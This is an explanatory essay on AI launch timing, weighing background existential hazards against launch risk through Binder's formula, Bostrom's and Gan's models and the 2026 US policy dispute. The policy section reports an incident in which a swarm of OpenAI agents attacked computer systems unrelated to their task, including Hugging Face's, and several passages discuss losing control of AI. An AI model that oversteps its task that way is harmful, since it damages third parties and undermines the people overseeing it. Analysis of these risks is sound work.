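# Whether AI's risk-reducing benefits require building general AI now rather than later

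## State risk, transition risk and the dispute over pace

General AI is artificial intelligence able to do most of the cognitive work that humans do. The term includes superintelligence, which is AI far better than humans at nearly all of that work. General AI might protect humanity against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, but it might also destroy humanity or take control of the future away from humans. Anyone who accepts both possibilities must decide whether developers should launch general AI as early as they can, for the sake of the protection, or wait while researchers make it safer. Most answers depend on a few probabilities and on a distinction between two ways that risk behaves over time.

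The harm at issue is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if it killed no one, but a pandemic that killed a billion people would not if the survivors could eventually rebuild. This high bar is one reason the yearly probabilities in the debate tend to look small.

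### Hazard rates

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year, provided that it has not happened already. Suppose that the hazard rate of existential catastrophe is 0.1 percent, or one in a thousand, every year. Humanity then has a 0.999 chance of getting through any single year. Its chance of getting through a century is 0.999 multiplied by itself a hundred times, about 0.905, which leaves a risk of about 9.5 percent over the century. (The answer falls a little short of 10 percent because humanity can suffer a final catastrophe only once.)

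The arithmetic assumes a constant hazard rate, but real dangers rise and fall. The rate for something that has never happened is also a judgement, because there is no record of past cases like the one insurers use for house fires.

The background hazard, which writers often label δ (delta), is the rate that matters most for the timing of general AI. It is the yearly chance, before anyone launches general AI, of existential catastrophe from other causes. These include nuclear war and engineered pandemics, even those created with the help of less capable AI.

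### Two ways for risk to behave over time

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks, which Toby Ord calls transition risks in *The Precipice* (2020).

State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. Nuclear arsenals are the standard example. Each year that rival states keep warheads ready to fire brings another chance of deliberate or accidental war, and twenty such years carry roughly twice the risk of ten. Transition risk is the one-off risk of moving from one condition to another. For example, a scheme to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space might permanently lower the risk from climate change, but a botched deployment could itself be catastrophic. The size of that danger depends mainly on how well the engineers understand what they are doing when they begin.

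People have good reason to leave a vulnerable condition quickly when they face a state risk, but to take time to prepare when they face a transition risk.

Launching general AI, meaning putting it to use in the world, looks like a transition. Before the launch, humanity lives with the background hazard. If the launch goes well, humanity gains a far more capable defence than it has ever had, which might detect a new pathogen early, block attacks by other AI systems or help states keep the peace. The state risk would then shrink or end. If the launch goes badly, there may be no second attempt, so writers on the subject tend to treat it as a gamble that humanity takes once, with safety from other dangers as part of the prize. This picture is idealised, because a launch that left several hostile governments with both general AI and their old arsenals might remove little of the background hazard.

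Much then depends on how the two kinds of risk compare in size. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, reports a critic's view that much of Bostrom's unease about fast progress in computer hardware comes from judging the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the transition risk from AI itself. She doubts that judgement because of the Great Filter. Astronomers can detect around 10<sup>22</sup> stars, yet nobody has seen a trace of a civilisation spreading among them, so some step between a bare star and such a civilisation must be extraordinarily hard. If that step still lies ahead, something stops nearly every species at humanity's stage. Runaway AI is an unlikely cause, since an AI that colonised space would be as visible as its makers. On this reasoning, the dangers that come before AI deserve more weight, including ones nobody has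 thought of yet. But the hard step may just as well lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of life, in which case the argument gives no reason for alarm.

### What a delay changes

The launch risk, or p, is the chance that general AI causes an existential catastrophe if developers launch it at a given date. The definition includes a date because the same project could be reckless in one year and tolerable ten years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, similarly rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that whether people lose control of a system depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong.

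Further research and preparation may lower launch risk. The rate of safety progress, r, is the proportion by which they lower it each year. Suppose, for illustration, that launch risk is 20 percent and r is 10 percent a year. Launch risk falls to 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two. The first year removes 2 percentage points and the second removes 1.8, and each later year removes slightly less than the one before.

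A delay is any later launch date than the one that would otherwise occur, whether it comes from slower development or from a halt. It has two effects on humanity's prospects:

- It adds years of background hazard, during which a war or a pandemic could end matters before anyone launches general AI at all.
- It adds years in which researchers and governments can make the launch safer.

Waiting exposes humanity to background hazards for longer but can make the launch of general AI safer. Because humanity has to survive both the wait and the launch, formal models of the timing problem calculate the date at which the loss from another year of waiting begins to exceed the gain. The background risk accumulates each year unless people reduce it by other means, while launch risk falls only if people do the work to reduce it. A year in which nobody learns anything about controlling AI systems therefore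 adds exposure to background hazards without making the launch safer.

The argument so far has considered only humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe, and people disagree about whether that is the right measure. On the person-affecting view, only the good of people who exist now matters, while the impersonal view also includes people who might exist later. As *Superintelligence 27* summarises it, the person-affecting view favours speed because people alive today risk dying within the next century and advanced technology might save them.

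### The dispute over pace in 2026

In 2026 the trade-off between speed and safety became a subject of open political dispute in the United States. In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including Amodei and other senior figures from the laboratories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted mechanisms for future coordination and did not call for a change of pace now.

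In September, Amodei (2026), the head of a leading laboratory, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he proposed three steps, from outside evaluators within companies to coordination between countries. He added that pacing does not mean halting. He was therefore asking for a delay but not a pause, which is a deliberate halt in developing or deploying more capable AI that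 is meant to be temporary. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, sided with him.

President Donald Trump rejected calls to regulate AI, saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). His main argument concerned China. He told reporters that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it there because "whoever wins AI, wins". TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes this remark and the Chinese government's reply, which dismissed the American warnings as "fearmongering". Trump held the same position on 19 November, when he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" and, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), promised to oppose "anything to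 control and stifle" it.

Trump's objection concerns who launches first and has little to do with the background hazard. Even if another year of waiting is worthwhile in a model that treats humanity as a single decision-maker, a government that expects a rival to use that year may decline to wait. Amodei partly shares this worry. Although he wanted to slow down, he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in his second essay, published on 30 November. His first reason was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The others were the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely.

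In his November essay, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed the first large stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend), as Avery Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei wanted Congress to require an industry-wide wait of 60 to 90 days and to let the government temporarily halt the development of advanced systems on safety grounds.

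These are short delays by the standards of the timing debate. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a six-week delay adds roughly one chance in 9,000 of catastrophe. The added risk is that high only if general AI arrives six weeks later everywhere, which a delay at one company might not cause. The safety gained by waiting six weeks is much harder to estimate.

Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published their own position, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If they are right, alignment research alone cannot bring launch risk close to zero for the most capable systems, however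 long it continues.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than slowing AI development, and have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Casar's reply to Amodei's essay: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." In a late September survey of 2,140 American adults, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). The Business Times judged that Democratic victories in the November midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely.

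The administration has relied on a voluntary accord it reached with leading technology companies on 29 September. On 3 December its officials met the companies to set dates for carrying it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to put minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones the White House announced limits how fast a company may advance.

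## Why needing general AI is not the same as needing it soon

The argument for launching general AI early, as a defence against other dangers, has four premises and two conclusions:

1. The background hazard is substantial.
2. General AI would cut it.
3. Nothing else would cut it as far. Humanity therefore needs general AI.
4. The hazard that builds up during a wait exceeds the launch risk that waiting removes. Humanity therefore needs general AI soon.

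Premises 1 to 3 compare a future with general AI to a future without it. Only premise 4 compares an early launch with a late one, so the second conclusion depends on premise 4.

Humanity could need general AI to end a hazard and still be safer waiting to build it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, that a successful launch of general AI would end it, and that nothing else would reduce it. Launch risk is 20 percent today, and ten years of research would cut it to 5 percent. Launching today gives humanity an 80 percent chance of survival. Waiting ten years gives it a 99 percent chance of surviving the wait and then a 95 percent chance of surviving the launch, or 94 percent overall. If ten years of research instead cut launch risk only to 19.5 percent, waiting would give a 79.7 percent chance, slightly worse than launching at once. The better launch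 date therefore depends on how much research reduces launch risk, even when the background hazard and general AI's power to end it stay the same.

The word "need" can express three different claims. Humanity needs general AI if no other available means would reduce the background hazard as much. It needs general AI eventually if launching at some date offers better prospects than never launching. It needs general AI soon if launching within the next few years offers better prospects than launching at any later date. The first claim does not imply even the second. A drug may be the only cure for a mild illness but kill half the people who take it, in which case a sensible patient would live with the illness.

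### The premises

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) defends the first premise by pointing out that the world without superintelligence is not safe either. He expects existential risk to grow as powerful technologies other than AI appear. But "substantial" is vague, and a hazard large enough to justify building general AI at some point may still be too small to justify hurrying.

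On the second premise, Bostrom adds that superintelligence could protect us by predicting the consequences of large decisions. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats the premise as almost true by definition, because an aligned superintelligence would pose no danger itself and would be powerful enough to eliminate every other danger. This argument holds only if the launch goes well and whoever controls the system uses it to protect everyone.

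The third premise is easier to dispute. McAleese considers a "reordering" strategy, in which developers build superintelligence before synthetic biology and nanotechnology mature, so that humanity faces one dangerous transition instead of several. He worries mainly that hurrying leaves less time for alignment research. Governments could still have superintelligence arrive first by slowing the other dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy Bostrom called differential technological development in his earlier book. McAleese concedes that the necessary coordination may be hard.

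Such alternatives affect the timing even if they cannot replace general AI permanently. Better vaccines and arms control might keep the danger low for twenty years and then fail. Premise 3 would then be true of the next thousand years but not of the next twenty. The harm from a delay therefore depends on the avoidable background hazard, the part that general AI would remove and nothing else would remove in the meantime. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and other measures could remove 0.04 percentage points of it while 0.01 would remain even after a successful launch, the avoidable part is 0.05 points. One participant in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued similarly that if people alive today could become safe by other means, both as individuals and as a civilisation, their interests would favour a much slower pace.

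To test the fourth premise, McAleese compares the risk that a year of waiting adds with the risk it removes. He guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point. He estimates that asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and the other existing state risks add only 0.003 percent a year. On those figures, waiting removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds, so the fourth premise fails. He does not think this settles the matter, because technologies that do not exist yet may pose far more risk than existing dangers.

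### An asteroid, a pathogen and an operation

Suppose an asteroid will destroy humanity in 200 years and only general AI could design a way to deflect it. Humanity would need general AI perhaps twenty years before the impact, so that engineers have time to build the defences, but the asteroid adds no risk in the meantime. If launch risk is 20 percent today and falls by 2 percent of its value each year, it will be below 3 percent in a century. Launching today would mean accepting the full 20 percent risk to remove a danger that leaves ample time to prepare.

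If a pathogen due to appear next year had a 30 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would need protection soon, but general AI launched today might not provide it in time. Even if the system designed a vaccine within days, people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. Bostrom makes the same point about medicine in general when he doubts that AI just short of general AI would lower death rates quickly. If a launch today had a 20 percent risk of killing everyone and a 10 percent chance of stopping the pathogen, it would cut the pathogen threat from 30 percent to 27 percent but add its own 20 percent risk. Humanity's chance of surviving the year would fall from 70 percent to about 58 percent. If developers are still three years from finishing general AI, hurrying cannot help against this pathogen.

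The third case, Bostrom's own comparison, is a patient with advanced heart disease who can expect to live several more months without surgery, with a small but rising daily risk of death. Bypass surgery might kill the patient on the operating table, but if it succeeded, the patient would live many more years in better health. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play is safe. The right choice depends partly on how much risk the patient will tolerate and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

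A patient can need an operation without needing it today, because a better surgeon may become available. Suppose that waiting carries a 1 percent risk of death each month, that surgery today carries a 10 percent risk, and that a better surgeon would reduce the surgical risk to 5 percent. If this surgeon arrives in three months, a patient who waits has a 92 percent chance of surviving both the wait and the operation, compared with 90 percent for surgery today. If the surgeon arrives in ten months, waiting gives only an 86 percent chance, so the patient should have the operation now.

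Bostrom's calculations show the same difference. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 by ending ageing. An immediate launch then increases life expectancy as long as its chance of killing everyone is below about 97 percent. When he lets the launch date vary, a risk far below that limit can still justify waiting. If the launch risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best date in his basic timing model is a little over nine years away.

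The comparison with surgery fits humanity as a whole less well. The patient will die within months, but a civilisation facing a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year might last for many centuries. The urgency comes from individual deaths, because Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in this paper.

Jan Kulveit, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also objected that the analysis hands the decision to a utilitarian planner and ignores what the patient wants, such as happy lives for their children or a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that the patient would still decide, and that analysing the trade-offs can inform the choice. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a patient who cares about their family's life after the operation may well choose a date that does not maximise years of life.

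### Why "eventually" sets no date

If the background hazard never falls towards zero, launching general AI is right at some point, however dangerous the launch. At a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity's chance of surviving without general AI is about 37 percent after 1,000 years and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000 years. That chance keeps shrinking towards zero, so even a launch with a 1 percent chance of success is better than never launching.

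This result compares launching with never launching, so it doesn't determine when to launch. Suppose that launch risk is 99 percent today and that research lowers it by 1 percent of its value each year. Launching today would give humanity a 1 percent chance of survival. After 200 years, launch risk would be about 13 percent, and humanity would have about an 82 percent chance of lasting that long, so its overall chance of survival would be about 71 percent. In this example, humanity needs general AI eventually but should still wait for generations.

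The result also depends on the hazard staying above some fixed level. If it started at 0.1 percent a year and halved every century, humanity would have about an 87 percent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. A launch with a 20 percent risk would then be worse than no launch, if a future without general AI could be about as good. The result is also based only on whether humanity survives in the end. In Bostrom's model, which also includes the value of the years people live before the launch, never launching can be best when launch risk is extremely high and research barely lowers it.

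Many people who oppose building superintelligence today accept that humanity should build it eventually. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, call for a global ban on advanced AI, but Yudkowsky writes in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that both of them would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They object to rushing because they believe a hurried attempt would kill everyone, including the sick and elderly people it was supposed to save.

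### Four meanings of "now"

A call to build general AI now can mean at least four things, and an argument for one may lend little support to the others.

| Meaning of "now" | What it rules out | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue development | A halt starting today | A halt would teach researchers little or might never end |
| Finish development as early as possible | Slower progress towards general AI | Researchers learn much more about safety from the finished system than from earlier ones |
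| Deploy widely once the system exists | Long testing and restricted use | Protection depends on wide use, and testing removes less risk than the wait adds |
| Forgo even a short delay | A wait of weeks or months | Even the next few weeks add more risk than they remove |

The claim that humanity will eventually need general AI counts against a permanent ban, but it is compatible with halting development for ten years and then restarting. Amodei wants companies to continue development but also to make use of short delays.

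Bostrom divides the time before launch into the period in which developers build general AI and any deliberate pause between finishing it and deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers finish, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help with their work. In many of his scenarios the best plan is therefore to finish quickly and then pause for months or a few years. He sums it up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is an argument for finishing early and against deploying immediately. (He acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, since companies may release and integrate systems gradually.)

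The need for protection is most directly a reason to deploy general AI, since even a finished system can't stop a pandemic unless someone uses it. But some protective uses may not require wide release. Bostrom mentions specialised applications of general AI that could produce medical breakthroughs before full deployment, and a closely supervised system might likewise design vaccines.

Rejecting even a short delay requires the most demanding version of premise 4. At a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a month of testing would be worth the delay if it lowered launch risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. The loss from a month's delay is greater on the person-affecting view, because about 170,000 people die every day.

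### If "later" is not available

All these comparisons treat the launch date as something humanity can choose. Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false dichotomy because people could instead take the time to do the job properly. A defender of launching early can reply that humanity has less choice than this assumes, and that if people give up the present opportunity, they may never build general AI at all.

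A temporary halt could become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* describes how calls for regulation might grow more frequent and more demanding as AI improves, until a proposal that seems absurd today becomes mainstream.

This reply must show that waiting is likely enough to prevent the launch forever, not just that it could. In the example where ten years of research cut launch risk from 20 percent to 5 percent, humanity has an 80 percent chance of survival if it launches today and a 94 percent chance if it waits. If never launching means certain catastrophe, waiting is a mistake only if it has more than about a 15 percent chance of preventing the launch forever. If humanity would have a 50 percent chance of surviving without general AI, that threshold rises to about 32 percent.

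The loss must also be permanent. If the halt lasted sixty years instead of ten, and research achieved nothing after the tenth year, humanity would still have an 89 percent chance, compared with 80 percent from launching today. The delay itself must also cause the loss. A nuclear war that permanently ended AI development would already be counted in the background hazard, so counting it again would exaggerate the case for speed.

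The problem is different if a rival would launch first, because general AI would arrive anyway, built by someone else. A defender of an early launch then has to show that the rival's launch would be more dangerous than launching today. If the rival's launch carried a 25 percent risk, waiting would reduce humanity's chance of avoiding disaster from 80 percent to at most 75 percent. If the rival's launch carried a 15 percent risk and came soon, waiting would leave humanity better off.

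The danger of losing the opportunity also depends on who delays and for how long. Bostrom notes that when a leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, the pause ends once a competitor catches up. Under a tightly enforced worldwide ban, nobody could continue development. The possibility that "later" never comes is therefore a much stronger argument against such a ban than against a few months of testing at one company.

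## The rule for when another year of waiting pays

In 2021 Binder turned the comparison in premise 4 into a formula, which Bostrom calls a minimalist timing model. It has only three inputs: the background hazard, today's launch risk, and the rate at which research lowers that risk. It uses them to calculate the best launch date and the stopping risk, p*, which is the launch risk at which further waiting is no longer worthwhile.

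### Deriving the rule

Binder supposes that humanity can launch superintelligence whenever it likes. If the system is aligned, humanity is safe for good and achieves its potential; if not, it goes extinct. The only aim is to maximise the chance of the good outcome, and the only choice is how many years, t, to wait before launching.

1. Humanity has to survive the wait. With a constant background hazard δ, its chance of lasting t years is exp(−δt), where exp is the exponential function. (This is the same compounding as in a yearly calculation, with the hazard spread evenly through the year.)
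2. The launch then has to go well. The chance of that is 1 − p(t), where p(t) is the launch risk after t years.
3. Humanity needs both, so its overall chance of success is exp(−δt) × (1 − p(t)).
4. Waiting a little longer shrinks exp(−δt) at the proportional rate δ per year. It raises 1 − p at a proportional rate equal to the yearly fall in p divided by 1 − p.
5. The product grows for as long as the gain outpaces the loss. Waiting therefore pays while the yearly fall in p, divided by 1 − p, exceeds δ.

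The rule divides by 1 − p because a background catastrophe leaves humanity worse off only if the launch would have succeeded. If launch risk is 50 percent, half of the futures that a nuclear war might cut short would have ended badly anyway. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent, waiting a year is then worthwhile if it lowers launch risk by more than 0.05 percentage points. McAleese's simpler comparison weighs the percentage points of risk that a year adds against those it removes. Whenever that comparison favours waiting, this rule does too.

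Bostrom summarises the rule as launching when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. "Improvement" here has to mean growth in the chance of success. If a year of work cuts launch risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, the risk falls by a tenth, but the chance of success rises only from 99 percent to 99.1 percent, a proportional gain of about 0.1 percent. A background hazard of 0.1 percent a year cancels that gain. Waiting can therefore stop being worthwhile even while researchers are still cutting launch risk by a tenth every year.

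Turning the rule into a date requires an assumption about how launch risk falls. Binder uses the simplest one, a constant proportional rate r, so that p(t) = p0 × exp(−rt), where p0 is launch risk today. (Because the fall is continuous, a rate of 10 percent lowers the risk by about 9.5 percent over a full year.) Launch risk then falls by r × p per year, and waiting pays while r × p / (1 − p) is greater than δ. Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the stopping risk:

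p* = δ / (δ + r)

The time that launch risk takes to fall from p0 to p* is the best wait:

wait = (1/r) × ln(p0 / p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If launch risk is already at or below p*, humanity should launch at once. The formula for p* does not include today's launch risk, so a higher starting risk lengthens the wait but does not change the risk at which humanity should launch.

### Working the numbers

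If launch risk is 10 percent today, safety progress runs at 10 percent a year, and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the stopping risk is 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1 percent. Launch risk takes about 23 years to fall that far. Humanity has a 97.7 percent chance of surviving those years and a 99 percent chance of surviving the launch, so its overall chance of survival is 96.7 percent, compared with 90 percent if it launches today.

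A background hazard of 1 percent a year makes the best wait much shorter. The stopping risk rises to 9.1 percent, and launch risk falls to that level in about one year. Waiting that year raises the chance of success only from 90 percent to 90.05 percent.

The table shows other combinations, all starting from a launch risk of 10 percent.

| Background hazard per year | Rate of safety progress per year | Stopping risk | Best wait | Chance of success at the best date |
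|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | None | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 9.5 years | 90.05% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 38 years | 92.5% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 23 years | 96.7% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% | 8 years | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 1 year | 90.05% |

Two of the rows have the same stopping risk and the same chance of success because safety progress is ten times the background hazard in both. The two rates are ten times lower in one row than in the other, which makes the wait ten times as long but doesn't change the odds.

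### Rates, totals and the length of the wait

In the main example, the first year of waiting removes almost a whole percentage point of launch risk and adds about a tenth of a point of background risk, so waiting is clearly better. People who argue about timing often compare totals instead, which can obscure this. A background hazard of 0.1 percent a year adds up to about 9.5 percent over a century, close to a launch risk of 10 percent, so someone might conclude that launching now and waiting are about equally dangerous. That comparison assumes a choice between launching today and waiting a century, which nobody has to make.

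Comparing totals can also wrongly favour waiting. Launch risk might be 10 percent, a hundred times the yearly background hazard of 0.1 percent, while research lowers launch risk by only 0.1 percent of its value each year. A year of waiting then removes 0.01 percentage points of launch risk but adds about 0.09 points of risk from the background hazard. In that case humanity should launch today, because its overall odds will never be better.

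In these examples the wait is longest, at about 38 years, when safety progress is about 2.5 percent a year, and it is shorter when progress is slower or faster. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his version, which counts the deaths of individuals as well as extinction. When progress is very slow, waiting reduces launch risk too little to justify the exposure. When it is very fast, launch risk soon falls so low that further waiting would add little. Humanity launches early in both cases, but with a risk of 10 percent when progress is very slow and 0.2 percent when it is very fast. Someone who favours an early launch may therefore be very pessimistic about safety research or very optimistic about it.

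However fast research goes, background hazard limits how long a wait can be justified. Even if waiting removed launch risk entirely, humanity would still have to survive until the launch. At a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity's chance of surviving drops below 90 percent after about 105 years, so a launch risk of 10 percent can never justify a longer wait. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the limit is about ten and a half years.

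### A ten-year break-even

In the online forum thread *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, Denkenberger (2025) offered a version of the test that needs no calculus. It uses the same figures, a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and a 10 percent risk from AI developed now. Ten years of delay would add about one percentage point of background risk. Denkenberger concluded that the delay makes sense if people can reduce the risk from AI to below 9 percent within the decade, and not otherwise.

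The exact threshold is slightly lower, at about 9.1 percent. Launch risk would have to fall by just under 1 percent of its value each year, a tenth of the rate in the main example.

Passing the break-even test shows only that a ten-year delay is better than no delay. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, waiting ten years would cut launch risk to 3.7 percent and give humanity a 95.4 percent chance of success. That easily passes the test, but waiting 23 years would be even better.

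### When the rule stops too early

The rule covers only the next short stretch of time. This does no harm if launch risk falls at a constant proportional rate, because each year of waiting then reduces the risk by less than the one before, so once waiting stops being worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again. But safety research may progress less smoothly, and following the rule can then mean launching just before a large improvement.

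Suppose launch risk will stay at 10 percent for five years and then drop to 2 percent, when researchers finish a method for checking what an AI system is trying to do. During those five years, waiting adds background risk without reducing launch risk, so following the rule would mean launching immediately. Humanity would then have a 90 percent chance of success, compared with 97.5 percent if it waited for the new method. Even if the method had only a 6 percent chance of working, waiting five years to find out would be worthwhile.

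The remedy is to calculate the chance of success for every possible launch date and pick the date with the highest. Gan (2026) gives a similar warning about scheduling a pause in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that a comparison at one moment cannot rank dates that are far apart. The claim that "another year would not help" is therefore a weak reason to launch unless whoever makes it has also considered waiting five or ten years.

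### What the model assumes

Binder's formula is short because it leaves a great deal out, but some of the omissions are harmless. The model assumes that an attempt to build superintelligence always produces one. If some attempts produced nothing, the choice between trying now and waiting would stay the same, provided that those attempts had only minor downsides. The model can also easily include a background hazard that changes over time, by using a different value of δ for each year. Four other assumptions matter more.

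In the model, humanity takes the whole risk on a single launch date. Gan replaces that launch with an 18-month period in which a company advances from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Part of the danger comes from running the current system and part from each step to a stronger one. A month's pause is worthwhile if the safety knowledge gained, multiplied by all the hazard still ahead, exceeds the hazard of running the current system for another month. Gan identifies this as Binder and Bostrom's condition, although the danger of waiting here comes from existing AI rather than from wars or pandemics.

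In Gan's main scenario, humanity has a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI if the company goes at full speed. At the start, pausing for a month does about 50 times as much good as harm, because the existing system is fairly safe and almost all the danger lies ahead. Just before the end of the sixteenth month, pausing starts to do more harm than good, because the current system has become dangerous to keep running and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. These figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. But they do show that the basic comparison still works when there is no single launch date.

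A successful launch also ends all background risk in Binder's model. Denkenberger similarly thinks superintelligence would probably solve nuclear and pandemic risks, though they would rise during the build-up to it. Michael Dickens, replying to Denkenberger, thought it very unclear whether AI would lower these risks at all. He guessed that AI which many people controlled or used as a tool would raise them, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. A superintelligence that acted as a world government would lower them if it did not kill everyone.

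If a successful launch would remove only part of the background hazard, that part replaces δ in the rule, at least for someone who wants humanity to survive until some fixed, distant date. If the launch would halve a hazard of 0.1 percent, the stopping risk in the main example would fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the wait would lengthen from 23 years to 30. If the launch would remove none of the hazard, waiting would be worthwhile for as long as research lowered launch risk at all.

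The third assumption, that all successful launches are equally good, may not hold, because the same aligned system could serve one dictator or everyone. If waiting gives people time to build fairer institutions, the yearly proportional improvement in the value of success should be added to the safety gain. An improvement of 0.1 percent a year would then offset a background hazard of 0.1 percent, even in a year when launch risk did not fall. If power becomes more concentrated during the wait, the same term counts against waiting. The model also ignores how well people live before the launch, because it treats the future after a success as overwhelmingly more valuable.

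Finally, the rule is for a single decision-maker who chooses the date for all humanity, whereas real developers have rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses several competing laboratories and divides the extra pressure to race into three parts: the laboratories' preference for earlier rewards, the danger that each imposes on everyone else, and the contest between them. The paper also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. The firms can go on racing forever if that risk is low, but not if it is high enough. Slowing down is harder to sustain if firms can hide how capable their systems are.

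### Why shared safety methods can backfire

Even without a race, decision-makers would choose different launch dates. Binder points out that most of them care more about their own survival, or that of their descendants and ideals, than about humanity's. A war could destroy a country without coming close to ending the human species. A government therefore faces a higher hazard than humanity does, and will accept a higher launch risk.

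Suppose a government sees a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, while humanity's background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. If safety work cuts launch risk by a tenth each year, the government will launch once that risk falls to 9.1 percent. That is rational for the government but too risky for everyone else, because humanity would do better to wait until the risk reached 1 percent.

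Binder warns that publishing a safety method could push launch risk into this gap. If launch risk is 12 percent, the government holds back. If researchers then publish a method that cuts the risk to 9 percent, the government launches at once, and humanity faces a new 9 percent chance of catastrophe. This is risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it more dangerously.

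However, the warning holds only if something could stop the government from launching while the researchers keep their method secret. Otherwise, ordinary progress would have brought launch risk down from 12 percent to 9.1 percent in less than three years, and the government would have launched then. Humanity's chance of success would have been 90.7 percent, slightly worse than the 91 percent with publication. A treaty that made every state wait until launch risk reached 1 percent would raise that chance to about 96.6 percent. On these figures, secrecy would be better if states had more than about a 6 percent chance of agreeing to such a treaty before the government launched.

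Economists have studied the same effect in other fields. As *Notes on risk compensation* recounts, Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or no compensation, but the evidence for it is especially strong in NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can win a race.

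The essay also models how far the effect could go. Outsiders do an amount S of safety work, and a laboratory then decides how capable a system to deploy. Capability, C, is measured by how much the laboratory gains if nothing goes wrong, and humanity's chance of survival is exp(−C/S). The laboratory's payoff is zero after a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, where k is the value it places on life without AI. Its best choice is C = S − k, or no deployment if S is smaller than k.

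Let k be 1. With one unit of safety work, the laboratory deploys nothing and humanity is certain to survive. With two units, it sets C at 1, and the chance of survival drops to 61 percent. With four units, it sets C at 3, and the chance drops to 47 percent. Each improvement in safety leads the laboratory to take so much more risk that humanity is less likely to survive.

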